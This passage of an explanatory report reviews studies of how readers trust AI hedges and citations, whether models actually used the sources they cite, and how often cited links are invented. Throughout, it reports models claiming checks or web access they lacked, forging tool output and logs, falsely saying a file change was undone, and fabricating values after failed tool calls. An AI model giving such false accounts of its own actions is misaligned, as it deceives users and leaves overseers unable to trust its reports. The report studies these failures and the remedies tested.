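The hedges improved accuracy even though they were meaningless. The system was right exactly half the time, so if the hedges had reduced agreement equally for right and wrong answers, the gains and losses would have cancelled out. They must therefore have reduced agreement more for wrong answers. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also attributed the improvement to less reliance on wrong answers, though participants still accepted some of them. A likely explanation is that the hedges prompted people to think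 harder or look elsewhere.

Random hedges would probably be less useful in a more accurate product. If a system were right 90% of the time, nine in ten of the hedges would appear in correct answers, and readers would spend most of their extra effort confirming those answers.

### Differences between phrases and languages

People distinguish sharply between phrases. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues measured how often people chose to rely on an answer in a trivia task when it began with a particular phrase:

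| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. Small differences could easily be due to chance, but the overall range is far too large for that. It is also much larger than the differences in accuracy that Liu and Cohan found between models' phrases. The studies used different tasks, but readers probably treat "pretty sure" and "certain" as further apart than the model's accuracy justifies.

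Most people read AI answers in languages other than English, or in several languages, and a hedge may affect readers differently in each. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested this with people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair. Participants saw a hard geography question and the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", then chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. Each person did this 30 times in each of their two languages.

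The researchers also had GPT-4o answer exam questions in each language, with a phrase expressing a level of confidence in each answer. To estimate how often a person who sees a strongly worded answer would rely on it and be misled, they multiplied how often people relied on strong phrases by the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong.

| Language | People relying on strong phrases | Strongly worded GPT-4o answers that were wrong | Estimated chance of being misled |
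|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers themselves tend to do. This extra hedging may not protect Japanese readers, because bilingual participants were more willing to rely on Japanese phrases than on English ones at every level of confidence, including hedges. People seem to take hedging less seriously as a warning where it is common.

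The estimates in the last column combine people's choices about geography with a model's errors on exam questions, so they are calculations rather than observed rates of people being misled. They leave out how often a model uses strong phrases, which for GPT-4o was 42% of the time in English and 80% in Mandarin. Mandarin is not in the table because the models produced too few hedges in that language for the researchers to run the test with people.

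Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely even more on plain answers, such as "The answer is...", than on ones that claim certainty. Many readers will therefore accept a wrong date if a model simply states it, without adding "certainly".

### Citations and stated trust

Citations also increase readers' trust, although the effect seems modest. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. Participants saw no citations, one citation or five, depending on their group.

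Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant, so having any citation seemed to matter more than how many there were. The increase from none to one was about a third of a point, while ratings within each group had a standard deviation of more than two points. The statistical test also makes the result look more certain than it is, because it treated about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten of them.

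The researchers added these citations to each finished answer by searching Google for relevant pages and attaching the top results. Like post-rationalised citations, they played no part in producing the answers, and participants had no way to know that.

Some participants instead got random citations, which the researchers had collected for other people's questions. After allowing for age, education and other personal characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that a citation raised trust by 0.39 points and that making it random lowered trust by 0.27. A random citation would still add about 0.13 points compared with none. They conclude that even random citations increase trust, but an effect this small is weak support for such a striking claim.

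Ding and colleagues counted a citation as checked when a participant hovered over its number to see the web address. Participants had less trust in answers whose citations they had checked. Checking may have revealed poor sources, but people may also have checked because they already doubted the answer. The researchers favor the second explanation, following a theory that people monitor others less when they trust them, but their data can't show which explanation is right.

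Participants who had checked an answer's random citations rated it 7.55 on average, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. So any benefit of an irrelevant link seems to have disappeared when people looked at its address. But seeing an irrelevant link didn't make them trust the chatbot's later answers less.

Because participants asked their own questions and the researchers did not grade the answers, the experiment can't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

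### Agreement with right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues studied responses to right and wrong AI answers separately in an experiment with 308 people. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right on four of them. The researchers varied whether Theta gave an explanation and whether it listed three sources. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Participants could open them but were asked not to search the web.

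The last column below is the average of participants' accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong.

| What the answer included | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

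When Theta's answers came without sources, people agreed with the wrong ones more often than with the right ones. This was because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The wrong answers were therefore often the ones people would have guessed anyway.

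Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers by about 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10, as a useful signal should. But participants who saw sources without an explanation still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers, and their overall accuracy was only slightly better than a coin toss.

The result is consistent with Ding and colleagues' finding that citations raise trust. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment, sources also made participants more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, while agreement with Theta fell. Some of those confident participants will have rejected Theta's answer after reading a source, and a study that recorded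 only confidence would not have detected the fall in agreement.

The sources in the experiment were better than many that readers will come across. If the pages had been irrelevant or wrong, opening them would have helped less and might have done harm.

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans lived there, but it also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. Participants still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Because the researchers had not added the contradictions themselves and there were only three, other features of those questions could account for some of the difference.

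### How often people open sources

A source can expose a mistake only if someone looks at it. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. On the four questions that came with sources, 45 participants opened at least one every time, and the other 74 did so only some of the time. Overall, participants opened a source for 26% of the answers that included sources.

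Participants who opened a source spent about twice as long on the question, 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. People who choose to open sources may be more careful in general, so the clicks may not explain the whole difference. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still ended up with its wrong answer 63% of the time. They may have opened a page without finding the relevant passage, or read it and believed Theta anyway.

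Ding and colleagues recorded even less checking, although they used a looser definition that counted hovering over a citation as a check. Participants hovered over a citation for 9.8% of the answers that had one, and 114 of 197 people never did so. Those who saw five citations were more likely to hover at least once than those who saw one (59 of 101 people against 24 of 96). Some of that difference could be accidental, since a pointer is more likely to pass over five numbers than one. Hovering revealed only the web address, so even people who did it deliberately could tell that a source was irrelevant but not whether it supported the claim.

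He and Liu (2026) found in *Seeing to Think?* that the layout of sources affects how often people open them. In their study, 372 people wrote short essays on public policy using an AI research assistant. One group saw clickable citations in the text, with the full list hidden behind a button. The others could preview each source's title, website and a short extract, either in a card that appeared on hovering, in a list below the answer or in a sidebar beside it. All participants had to exchange at least four messages with the AI and cite at least four sources. The figures are averages per participant for the whole session.

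| Layout | Hovers over citations or source cards | Times a source was opened | Time spent reading sources | Citations in the essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden list | 23.7 | 4.5 | 69 seconds | 5.4 |
| Card on hovering | 22.8 | 1.2 | 23 seconds | 5.4 |
| List below the answer | 36.1 | 2.2 | 41 seconds | 5.5 |
| Sidebar | 41.1 | 2.6 | 52 seconds | 5.5 |

The AI's answers contained about 26 citations per session, and participants opened few of them. In every layout, participants cited sources in their essays more often, on average, than they opened them, and with hover cards they did so more than four times as often. Many participants must have cited pages they had seen only as a title and an extract, or not at all.

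People opened the most sources in the layout that showed the least information about them. The previews may have made opening a page seem unnecessary, although a few lines often leave out the sentence that matters. Previews did encourage people to look over more sources when the cards were always visible, as the hover counts for the list and the sidebar show.

He and Liu found no significant effect of layout on how much participants said they trusted the AI, even though reading time varied threefold. A survey of trust alone would have missed the differences in how they used the sources. The counts also don't show how often people open sources in everyday use. Participants were paid, and the requirement to cite four sources gave them a reason to look at citations that someone with a quick question wouldn't have.

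## Whether the model looked anything up

A model may write the same sentence with the same link whether it has just read the page or recalled the fact from training. For example, a chatbot might answer that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in March 1932 and link to a page on the bridge's history. It could have arrived at this answer in five ways, and an activity record is enough to distinguish only some of them.

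| What happened | What a detailed activity record shows | What the reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| No lookup ran | No entries | Whether the model remembered correctly |
| A search ran, but the model opened no page | A search | How much text came with the search results |
| A page or tool returned nothing usable | Often an opened page or a completed call | That the result was blank, blocked or cut off |
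| The model read the page but answered from memory | A search and an opened page | That the page played no part in the answer |
| The model read the page and used it | A search and an opened page | That the date came from the page |

OpenAI's web search tool keeps a record this detailed, but developers who build products on such a tool decide how much of the record to display. If a product shows only a list of pages, the reader has to guess which ones the model read.

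### Why "I checked" is weak evidence

The product's software adds an entry to the activity record when a lookup runs. The model generates "I checked the museum's website" the same way it generates the rest of its text, so it can write this when no lookup has run. If the answer mentions a check but a record that normally lists lookups is empty, the record is more reliable than the answer's wording. In that case, the answer comes from the model's memory, and any link in it may too.

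False claims of this kind are easiest to identify when a chatbot has no tools. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examines public logs of a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot could not open web pages or run code, so every claim to have done either was false. The researchers used language models to screen 11,429 conversations involving Python, then read the likely cases themselves. In 450 conversations, the user seemed to assume an ability that the chatbot lacked. Users most often seemed to assume that it had web access (221 conversations), and in 84 conversations they seemed to expect it to run code.

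The model often answered as if it had looked something up or run code when it had not. After one user linked to a page of documentation, it replied with "key points from the linked website", but the points described a different method from the one on the page. In another conversation, it claimed to have reviewed a particular file on the code-sharing site GitHub. A third user asked which of eleven numbers added up to 389. The model wrote a short program and presented two sets of four numbers as the program's output. Both sets add up to 389, but one contains a 6 and the other a 14, neither of which was on the user's list.

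O'Brien and colleagues counted explicit refusals, such as "I cannot browse the internet", rather than these fabrications, and found at least one refusal in 30.7% of the 450 conversations. The other 69.3% were not all fabrications, since the model sometimes added a caveat or offered a program the user could run instead. The share with a refusal was 25.3% when users assumed web access and 62.9% when they asked for pictures or other non-text output. One likely reason for the difference is that text can much more easily give the false impression that the model read a page than that it drew a picture.

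Asking the model whether it really checked produces more text of the same kind. One user questioned the chatbot for several turns about "random" numbers it claimed to have drawn before it described them as "purely hypothetical examples". When other users asked what it could do, its answers included abilities it lacked. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that products should show, outside the conversation, what an assistant can do and which commonly expected features it lacks.

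The problem has continued into 2026 with models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model). One test used prompts that called for a tool the model did not have. Mythos Preview avoided pretending to have the tool in 84.8% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35.1% for the older Opus 4.5. That is a large improvement, but Mythos Preview still failed about one time in seven. The prompts targeted this error, so the figures don't measure how often it occurs in everyday use.

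Earlier Claude models often responded to these prompts by writing a fake tool call and a fake result. A reader could easily mistake this text for an activity record, but the product displays the real record outside the answer. Anything inside the answer is text the model wrote, even if it looks like a log.

Models with working tools also make false claims about using them. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) examined problems that users of AI coding tools had reported on GitHub. Of the 547 reports they confirmed as safety failures, 86 involved an unsupported claim that the AI had done or investigated something, and 53 involved forged evidence, such as fake logs. Some reports could fall into both groups. In a case from September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that it had undone a change to a settings file and that comparing the versions showed no differences, but the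 change was still there.

People post reports when something has gone wrong, so these counts can't show how often coding tools make false claims. The reports do show that a detailed account of a check can be as false as a bare "I checked". In the September case, the user could only find out that the account was false by looking at the file.

### A search without an opened page

When the record shows a search but no opened page, the model may have received only titles and short extracts. An extract from a page about the bridge might mention that the two halves of the arch met in August 1930 and stop before the opening date. A model that received only this extract could give 1930 as the year the bridge opened and cite the page, even though the page gives the right date two paragraphs later.

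A search alone can also give the model the text it needs, because some systems deliver passages from pages with the search results. In the system that Wallat and colleagues tested, the search gave the model five passages of 100 tokens (about 75 English words) each. The record might therefore show only a search even though the model had the sentence it needed. It would still be an exaggeration for the model to claim that it had "read the article".

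### When the lookup returns nothing usable

A page can open without giving the model anything to work with. It might contain only a login form, or a table that failed to load. The model then has to notice the problem and report it, or else fill the gap. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested which of these models do, using simulated company databases instead of web pages:

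1. A user asks for an exact value that only the tool can supply, such as the balance of an account at a fictional bank.
2. The software forces the model to call the tool.
3. The tool returns a result with no usable value in it, and returns the same result if the model tries again.
4. A second model compares the answer with what the tool returned and gives the answer one of four labels.

For a tool that returned garbled characters instead of a balance, the labels would apply as follows:

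- **Honest report:** the model explains that the account service returned an unreadable value.
- **Unfaithful refusal:** the model withholds the balance but gives a false reason, for example that it has no access to account balances.
- **Hedged response:** the model gives a balance and warns that it may be wrong.
- **Fabrication:** the model gives a balance without a warning. It may have invented the figure or copied out the garbled characters.

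The researchers wrote 1,024 questions across 16 subject areas and eight kinds of failure. Of these, 336 turned out to ask for something outside the tool's stated purpose, so a model that refused on those grounds would have been telling the truth. They based their main results on the remaining 688. Their "dishonest" rate combines fabrications and unfaithful refusals.

The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an instruction to base its answer on the value the tool returned, like one a business might write for its own assistant. It gave dishonest responses to 97 of 688 questions (14.10%), and all but one were fabrications. The rate depended heavily on how the tool failed. Each row in this table covers 86 questions.

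| What the tool returned | Status the tool reported | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| A server error | Error | 0% |
| A timeout | Error | 0% |
| A result cut off before the value | Success | 3.5% |
| No data | Success | 8.1% |
| A result without the requested field | Success | 14.0% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | Success | 18.6% |
| Garbled characters in place of the value | Success | 23.3% |
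| The word "redacted" in place of the value | Success | 45.3% |

Whenever the tool reported an error, the model disclosed it. All of the model's dishonest responses came after the tool had reported success, and they were most common when the result contained something other than a real value where the value should have been. An activity record based on the same status reports would show those calls as successful, so the reader would get no warning in the cases where the model was likely to mislead them.

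The wording of the answers almost never included a warning either. Across the experiment's conditions, only one of 5,111 responses gave a value and cautioned that it might be unreliable.

Copying out the useless content counts as fabrication in the 45.3% figure. A customer who reads "Your balance is redacted" will realise something is wrong, but an invented balance of $4,182.30 looks normal. The published rates combine the two, so they don't show how often a reader would have been fooled.

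The most effective remedy was a short added instruction that listed what counted as a retrieval failure and required the model to write, before answering, whether retrieval was OK or had FAILED. The dishonest rate fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, or six of the 688 questions. Two other versions told the model to verify the tool's result but gave it no such way to report a failure, and they worked less well, with rates of 4.51% and 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model mainly lacked an approved alternative to answering. They also checked the standard instructions in nine software kits for building AI agents, and none covered what a model should do when a tool fails.

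The model writes the status line itself, just as it writes "I checked", but the line seems to have been fairly trustworthy in this experiment. When the model wrote FAILED, the response that followed was an honest report more than 99% of the time. Because every tool call failed, the experiment can't show how often the instruction would lead a model to reject a good result.

For the same reason, the 14.10% rate applies only to answers given after a failed lookup, and the share of all answers affected would be much lower in a product whose tools usually work. Fabrication also occurred in the three other models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two open models from OpenAI, but the study included no model from 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which labelled the responses, belongs to the same family as the main model tested, and the researchers compared its labels with a person's on only 30 responses.

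### When the answer came from memory

A model can receive the full text of a good page and still answer from what it learned in training. If it then cites the page, the citation is post-rationalised. Wallat and colleagues give the example of asking for Germany's capital. A model that learned the answer in training writes "Berlin", then looks for a page to support it. It might cite a page stating that Berlin is the capital, which supports the claim, or a page about Berlin's nightlife, which only contains the word.

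Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the page, the page supports the statement, and the page influenced the statement. A reader can open the page to check whether it supports the statement, but can't tell from the screen whether it influenced the statement. Researchers can't observe that influence directly either, so Wallat and colleagues devised a test in which they plant words in the model's sources.

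Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with smaller models ("RAG" is short for retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model writes its answer from retrieved text). In one of their examples, it went like this:

1. **Answer.** The model received five passages and the question of who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It had to answer from the passages and end each sentence with one citation. It named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from an article about him.
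2. **Plant.** The researchers copied four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", and added them to the end of a passage the model had not cited. This was the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, which did not mention Ledger or the film.
3. **Ask again.** The model received the same question and passages, with only those four words added.
4. **Check.** The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

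Only a few matching words had been added to the cartoon passage. That was no reason for the citation to move if it was based on where the model's information came from, so the change suggests that the model chose the source by matching words.

Khan and Bhuyan added a control that the original study lacked. They worked out how often the model would cite the passage without the planted words, and subtracted that from how often it cited the passage with them. In the main version of the test, the control rate is zero. Removing the planted words restores the original text exactly, and the model's output had no randomness, so it would repeat its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that sentence.

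The control matters more in another version, where the researchers planted the words in a passage that the original answer already cited for a different sentence. The new answers cited that passage between 79% and 90% of the time, but the planted words had not caused those citations, because all of the original answers had cited it too. Without that comparison, the result would look like widespread post-rationalisation.

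The base model in the replication was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. Khan and Bhuyan compared it with three models that other researchers had made by training it to search for information, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. The table gives the share of cited sentences whose citation moved to the altered passage in the main version of the test. The first three datasets draw on Wikipedia and the fourth on other web pages.

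| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Training on correct answers brought no detectable improvement. The only statistically significant difference from the base model was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. The lack of improvement is expected, because the rewards don't penalize a model for citing the wrong passage if its answer is right. The study could reliably detect differences of about seven points, so it may have missed smaller improvements. The three trained models normally run their own searches, but here they had to work from five fixed passages. Their citations might be better or worse when they do their own searching.

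Wallat and colleagues had reported much higher rates for Command R+, a far larger model from Cohere. It cited the altered page in 57% of cases when they planted the words in a relevant page it had not cited, and in 12% when they used a random page. But the studies also differed in other ways, so these figures don't show that small models cite more faithfully. For example, Wallat and colleagues counted only the cases where the original statement reappeared in the new answer, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every case.

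Khan and Bhuyan claim more than their test supports when they describe their result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. The test measures how often a citation moves when researchers plant a decoy made from the model's own words, and most real searches contain no such decoy. The rate could also be too low, because a model that answered from memory and then cited the best matching page would pass if it kept citing that page, even though the page played no part in the answer.

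The planted words also change what the passage contains. Once "Heath Ledger plays the" appears in the cartoon summary, a model instructed to answer from the passages could reasonably treat it as a source for Ledger's role. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not examine individual cases to see how often it applied. They also always added the words at the end of the passage, so some citations may have shifted because models give more weight to text there.

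### What a post-rationalised citation is worth

A citation can help a reader check a claim even if the model did not use the cited page. As with a link written from memory, a reader who opens the page can confirm the Sydney Harbour Bridge's opening date if the page gives it, but not if the page only mentions the bridge.

Khan and Bhuyan argue that post-rationalisation defeats this check, because a reader who opens the cited passage finds the claim's wording there and is reassured. But in their experiment, the wording was there only because they had planted it. The real cartoon summary contains nothing about Heath Ledger. If a real page does state the claim, the reader has learned that a page supports it, which is what they set out to check, but they still don't know how the model reached its answer.

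That mistake can still matter. A model that looks for pages that agree with its answer may pass over a retrieved page that contradicts the answer, so one supporting link doesn't show that the sources as a whole agreed. An answer from memory may also be years out of date, even though the accompanying search makes it look current. If someone asks who runs a company, the model might name a former chief executive from memory and cite an old article that names the same person.

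The model's process matters most to readers who can't judge the source themselves. Anyone can find an opening date on a history page, but Wallat and colleagues point out that legal and medical documents can be too complex for simple fact-checking. A patient who can't follow a clinical paper relies on the model to have read it properly. A post-rationalised citation gives that patient little more reason to trust the answer than no citation would.

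### When the model used the page

The activity record is the same whether the model used the page or ignored it, but readers can sometimes judge from the claim itself. If the answer gives last night's football score and the linked report has the same score, the model almost certainly looked it up, because it can't have learned the score in training. Sethi and colleagues similarly used fictional companies to rule out memory as a source of the right answer. A match on a famous date, such as the opening of the bridge, is very weak evidence of a lookup because the model may have learned the date in training.

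A reader who supplies the document can test whether the model uses it by changing it. Wallat and colleagues reason that if the relevant information in a cited document changes, a model that relied on it should change its answer or turn to other evidence. For example, the reader could paste in a report that gives a project's cost as $4 million, ask for the cost, then change the figure to $6 million and ask again in a new conversation. If the answer changes to $6 million, the model is using the document. If it stays at $4 million and still cites the report, the figure is coming from somewhere else.

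## Whether the cited source exists

Suppose a chatbot says that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in March 1932 and links to a magazine article called "Opening Day on the Bridge", but the link leads to a "page not found" message. The magazine may have deleted the article, or the chatbot may have given the wrong address for a real article or invented both the article and the address. A record of what the chatbot did might help, but many products don't show one, and a reader can usually find out which happened in a few minutes without it.

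### Checking a link or a reference

1. **Open the link.** If a page loads, compare its title and author with the ones in the answer. Some sites send every mistaken address to their home page, so a page that loads is not necessarily the cited one.
2. **If the link fails, look for an archived copy.** The Wayback Machine, a free public archive of web pages, accepts any address. A saved copy of the article shows that the link is dead and not invented, and the reader can check the claim against the copy. The lack of a copy shows much less, because the archive has not saved every page.
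3. **Search for the exact title and the author.** If the title turns up at another address, the source is real and only the link is wrong. If nothing turns up, it is worth trying a few distinctive words from the title with the author's surname.
4. **For a research paper, look up the DOI.** A DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent code that a publisher registers for a paper. Entering it on the DOI Foundation's website should bring up the publisher's page for the paper, where the reader can compare the title, authors, journal and year.

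An identifier such as a DOI is not enough to show whether a cited paper exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) mentions a 2024 medical study in which chatbots gave the right DOI for only 16–20% of the real papers they cited. It also mentions an early test in which ChatGPT made up five medical papers and gave them database numbers that belonged to unrelated papers. The reader has to compare the citation's other details with the published record.

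A source may also exist even when a search fails to find it. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used software to check 2.2 million references in 56,381 published papers on AI and computer security. The software found no close match for 2,530 titles, so 16 research assistants spent about a month looking for them by hand. Of these references, 1,301 were valid and another 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid, 136 because they had wrong details and 603 because they could not be traced.

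One of the references with wrong details was to "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR". Two databases returned nothing for that title, but the authors had published a paper at the same conference under a much longer title that spelled out the abbreviations. To check an untraceable reference to a 2021 conference paper, the researchers went through the complete proceedings and confirmed that the paper wasn't there. A search like this gives about the best evidence a reader can get that a paper doesn't exist, and many journals and conferences put their tables of contents online.

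Search results can also include papers that don't exist. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them. Xu and colleagues found one such entry for a nonexistent paper, supposedly from an engineering education journal, with a volume number that didn't fit the journal's records. They also found 16 papers that cited a well-known 2020 paper under the same wrong title. A reader should therefore look for the paper itself or the publisher's page for it.

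### Paywalls and blocked requests

A link that leads to a paywall or login page still works. If the page shows the title and author, the reader has confirmed that the source exists, but not what it contains.

Software that checks links has more trouble because many sites refuse automated requests, typically with error 403 ("forbidden") or 429 ("too many requests"). A missing page normally returns 404. Rao and colleagues took 600 links that their software couldn't classify and opened them again in a real browser. Of the 383 that had returned 403, 16% displayed normally, 84% showed a paywall or another block, and only one was dead. Of the 65 that had failed to connect, nearly half were dead.

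The 84% figure shows that the sites were working, but not that each article existed. A publisher may block a request before checking whether anything exists at the address. Someone who reaches a block page that doesn't show the article's title should treat the link as unchecked and search for the cited title.

### Early tests with news articles

In 2024, Nieman Lab reported that ChatGPT was making up links to the websites of at least ten publications covered by licensing deals with OpenAI, including the Financial Times and The Atlantic. The reporter had asked for links to the publications' best-known work, such as Pulitzer Prize winners. The articles were real, so a title search would have found them.

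The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran a larger test in March 2025, described in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers gave eight AI search tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok-3, excerpts from ten articles from each of 20 publishers. They asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. The task was easy for an ordinary search engine, because they had picked excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results.

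The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, according to Fortune (2025). Some tools invented links, and some linked to copies of the article on other sites. The 60% also covers other errors, such as naming the wrong article, so it is not the rate of invented links.

DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports a later comparison in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters found serious sourcing problems in 31% of more than 3,000 responses from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. That category covers missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, which can occur even when every link works, so the figure doesn't show whether invented links to news have become rarer.

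### How many links fail

Rao and colleagues used software to request each link's address and counted the link as failed if the site did not respond or returned an error other than 403. The software then looked for each failed address in the Wayback Machine. If the archive had a copy from any date, they classed the link as dead. Otherwise, they classed it as invented.

They first applied this to ten systems that had answered 100 research tasks in Chinese and English. Two were deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, and the other eight were models with ordinary web search. The paper gives the total as 53,090 links, but its counts for the ten systems add up to only 23,269. The larger figure may include links from some of the 13 other systems that the researchers left out of the analysis.

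| System | Links | Failed | Classed as invented | Classed as dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
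| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Between 5% and 18% of links failed, and the researchers classed 3% to 13% as invented. All ten systems are from 2025 or earlier, so current products may do better or worse.

The deep research agents had a pooled invented rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the other systems. But Gemini's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links, so the pooled rate mostly reflects Gemini's. OpenAI's agent had a lower invented rate than six of the eight ordinary search systems. Rao and colleagues suggest that the agent may cite only pages it has visited, though they had no way to check. On this evidence, readers can infer little about whether a product's links are real from the fact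 that it is a deep research agent.

### Why the invented rate is uncertain

Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented links conservative lower bounds. This seems too strong, because some errors in their method raise the rates. For example, in a set of 1,000 links, 40 might be invented and another 40 might be dead links to pages that once existed. If the archive saved only 30 of those pages, the method would count the other 10 links as invented and report a rate of 5% instead of 4%. The researchers acknowledge this problem in the same footnote where they call the rates lower bounds.

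Connection failures also raise the rate. The software counted links it couldn't connect to as failed, but about half of the ones the researchers reopened in a browser were not dead.

Other errors make the measured rate too low. An invented address can lead to a site's home page and count as working. If the address is on the site of a publisher that blocks automated requests, it can return a 403 error, which isn't counted as a failure. The researchers argue that excluding 403 errors makes their rates conservative, but if nearly all of those links are live, as their own audit suggests, the exclusion hides very few failures. Nobody knows the net effect of these errors, so it is safer to treat 3–13% as a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

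The zeros in the table are for four OpenAI models, which had about 109 failed links between them, none with a copy in the archive. Rao and colleagues infer that these models made up every link that failed. That may be right, since the archive would normally have copies of at least a few real pages that had disappeared. But the researchers extracted the links from the text automatically, and a real address that picked up a stray bracket or tracking code could also fail and have no archived copy.

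### Subjects and longer lists

The second dataset contained 168,021 links that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 gave when answering questions written by experts in 32 fields. Overall, 8.2% of the links failed. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and it varied more between fields within a single model. Claude's rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine. In medicine, GPT-5.1's rate was 7.1% and Gemini's was 5.3%.

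Rao and colleagues collected the addresses behind these figures from the lists of pages that each company's search tool returned, not from the citations a reader sees in the answers. Most of these failures are therefore probably pages that had moved or disappeared. The paper's range of 3–13% for invented links comes only from the ten systems in the table.

More links did not make each link more reliable:

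| Model | Links per question | Failed | Failed links per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.7 | 4.2% | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.3 | 9.4% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.4 | 8.5% | 3.9 |

Three models are too few to show that long lists cause failures. Among the ten earlier systems, OpenAI's deep research agent cited 41 links per task, far more than the company's ordinary search models, yet a smaller share of its links were invented. But a long list is clearly no reason to skip opening the links.

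The failure rate in everyday use may be lower. Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing software, checked 16 million links cited by six AI assistants. According to the summary in beSpacific's *New Study*, 2.38% of the links ChatGPT cited returned a 404 error, compared with a baseline of 0.84%. Among links that people clicked, the rate was 1.01%, compared with a baseline of 0.15%. Ahrefs counted only 404 errors, which partly explains why its rates are lower than those of Rao and colleagues. Its count also doesn't separate invented links from links that once worked.

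### A tool that checks links

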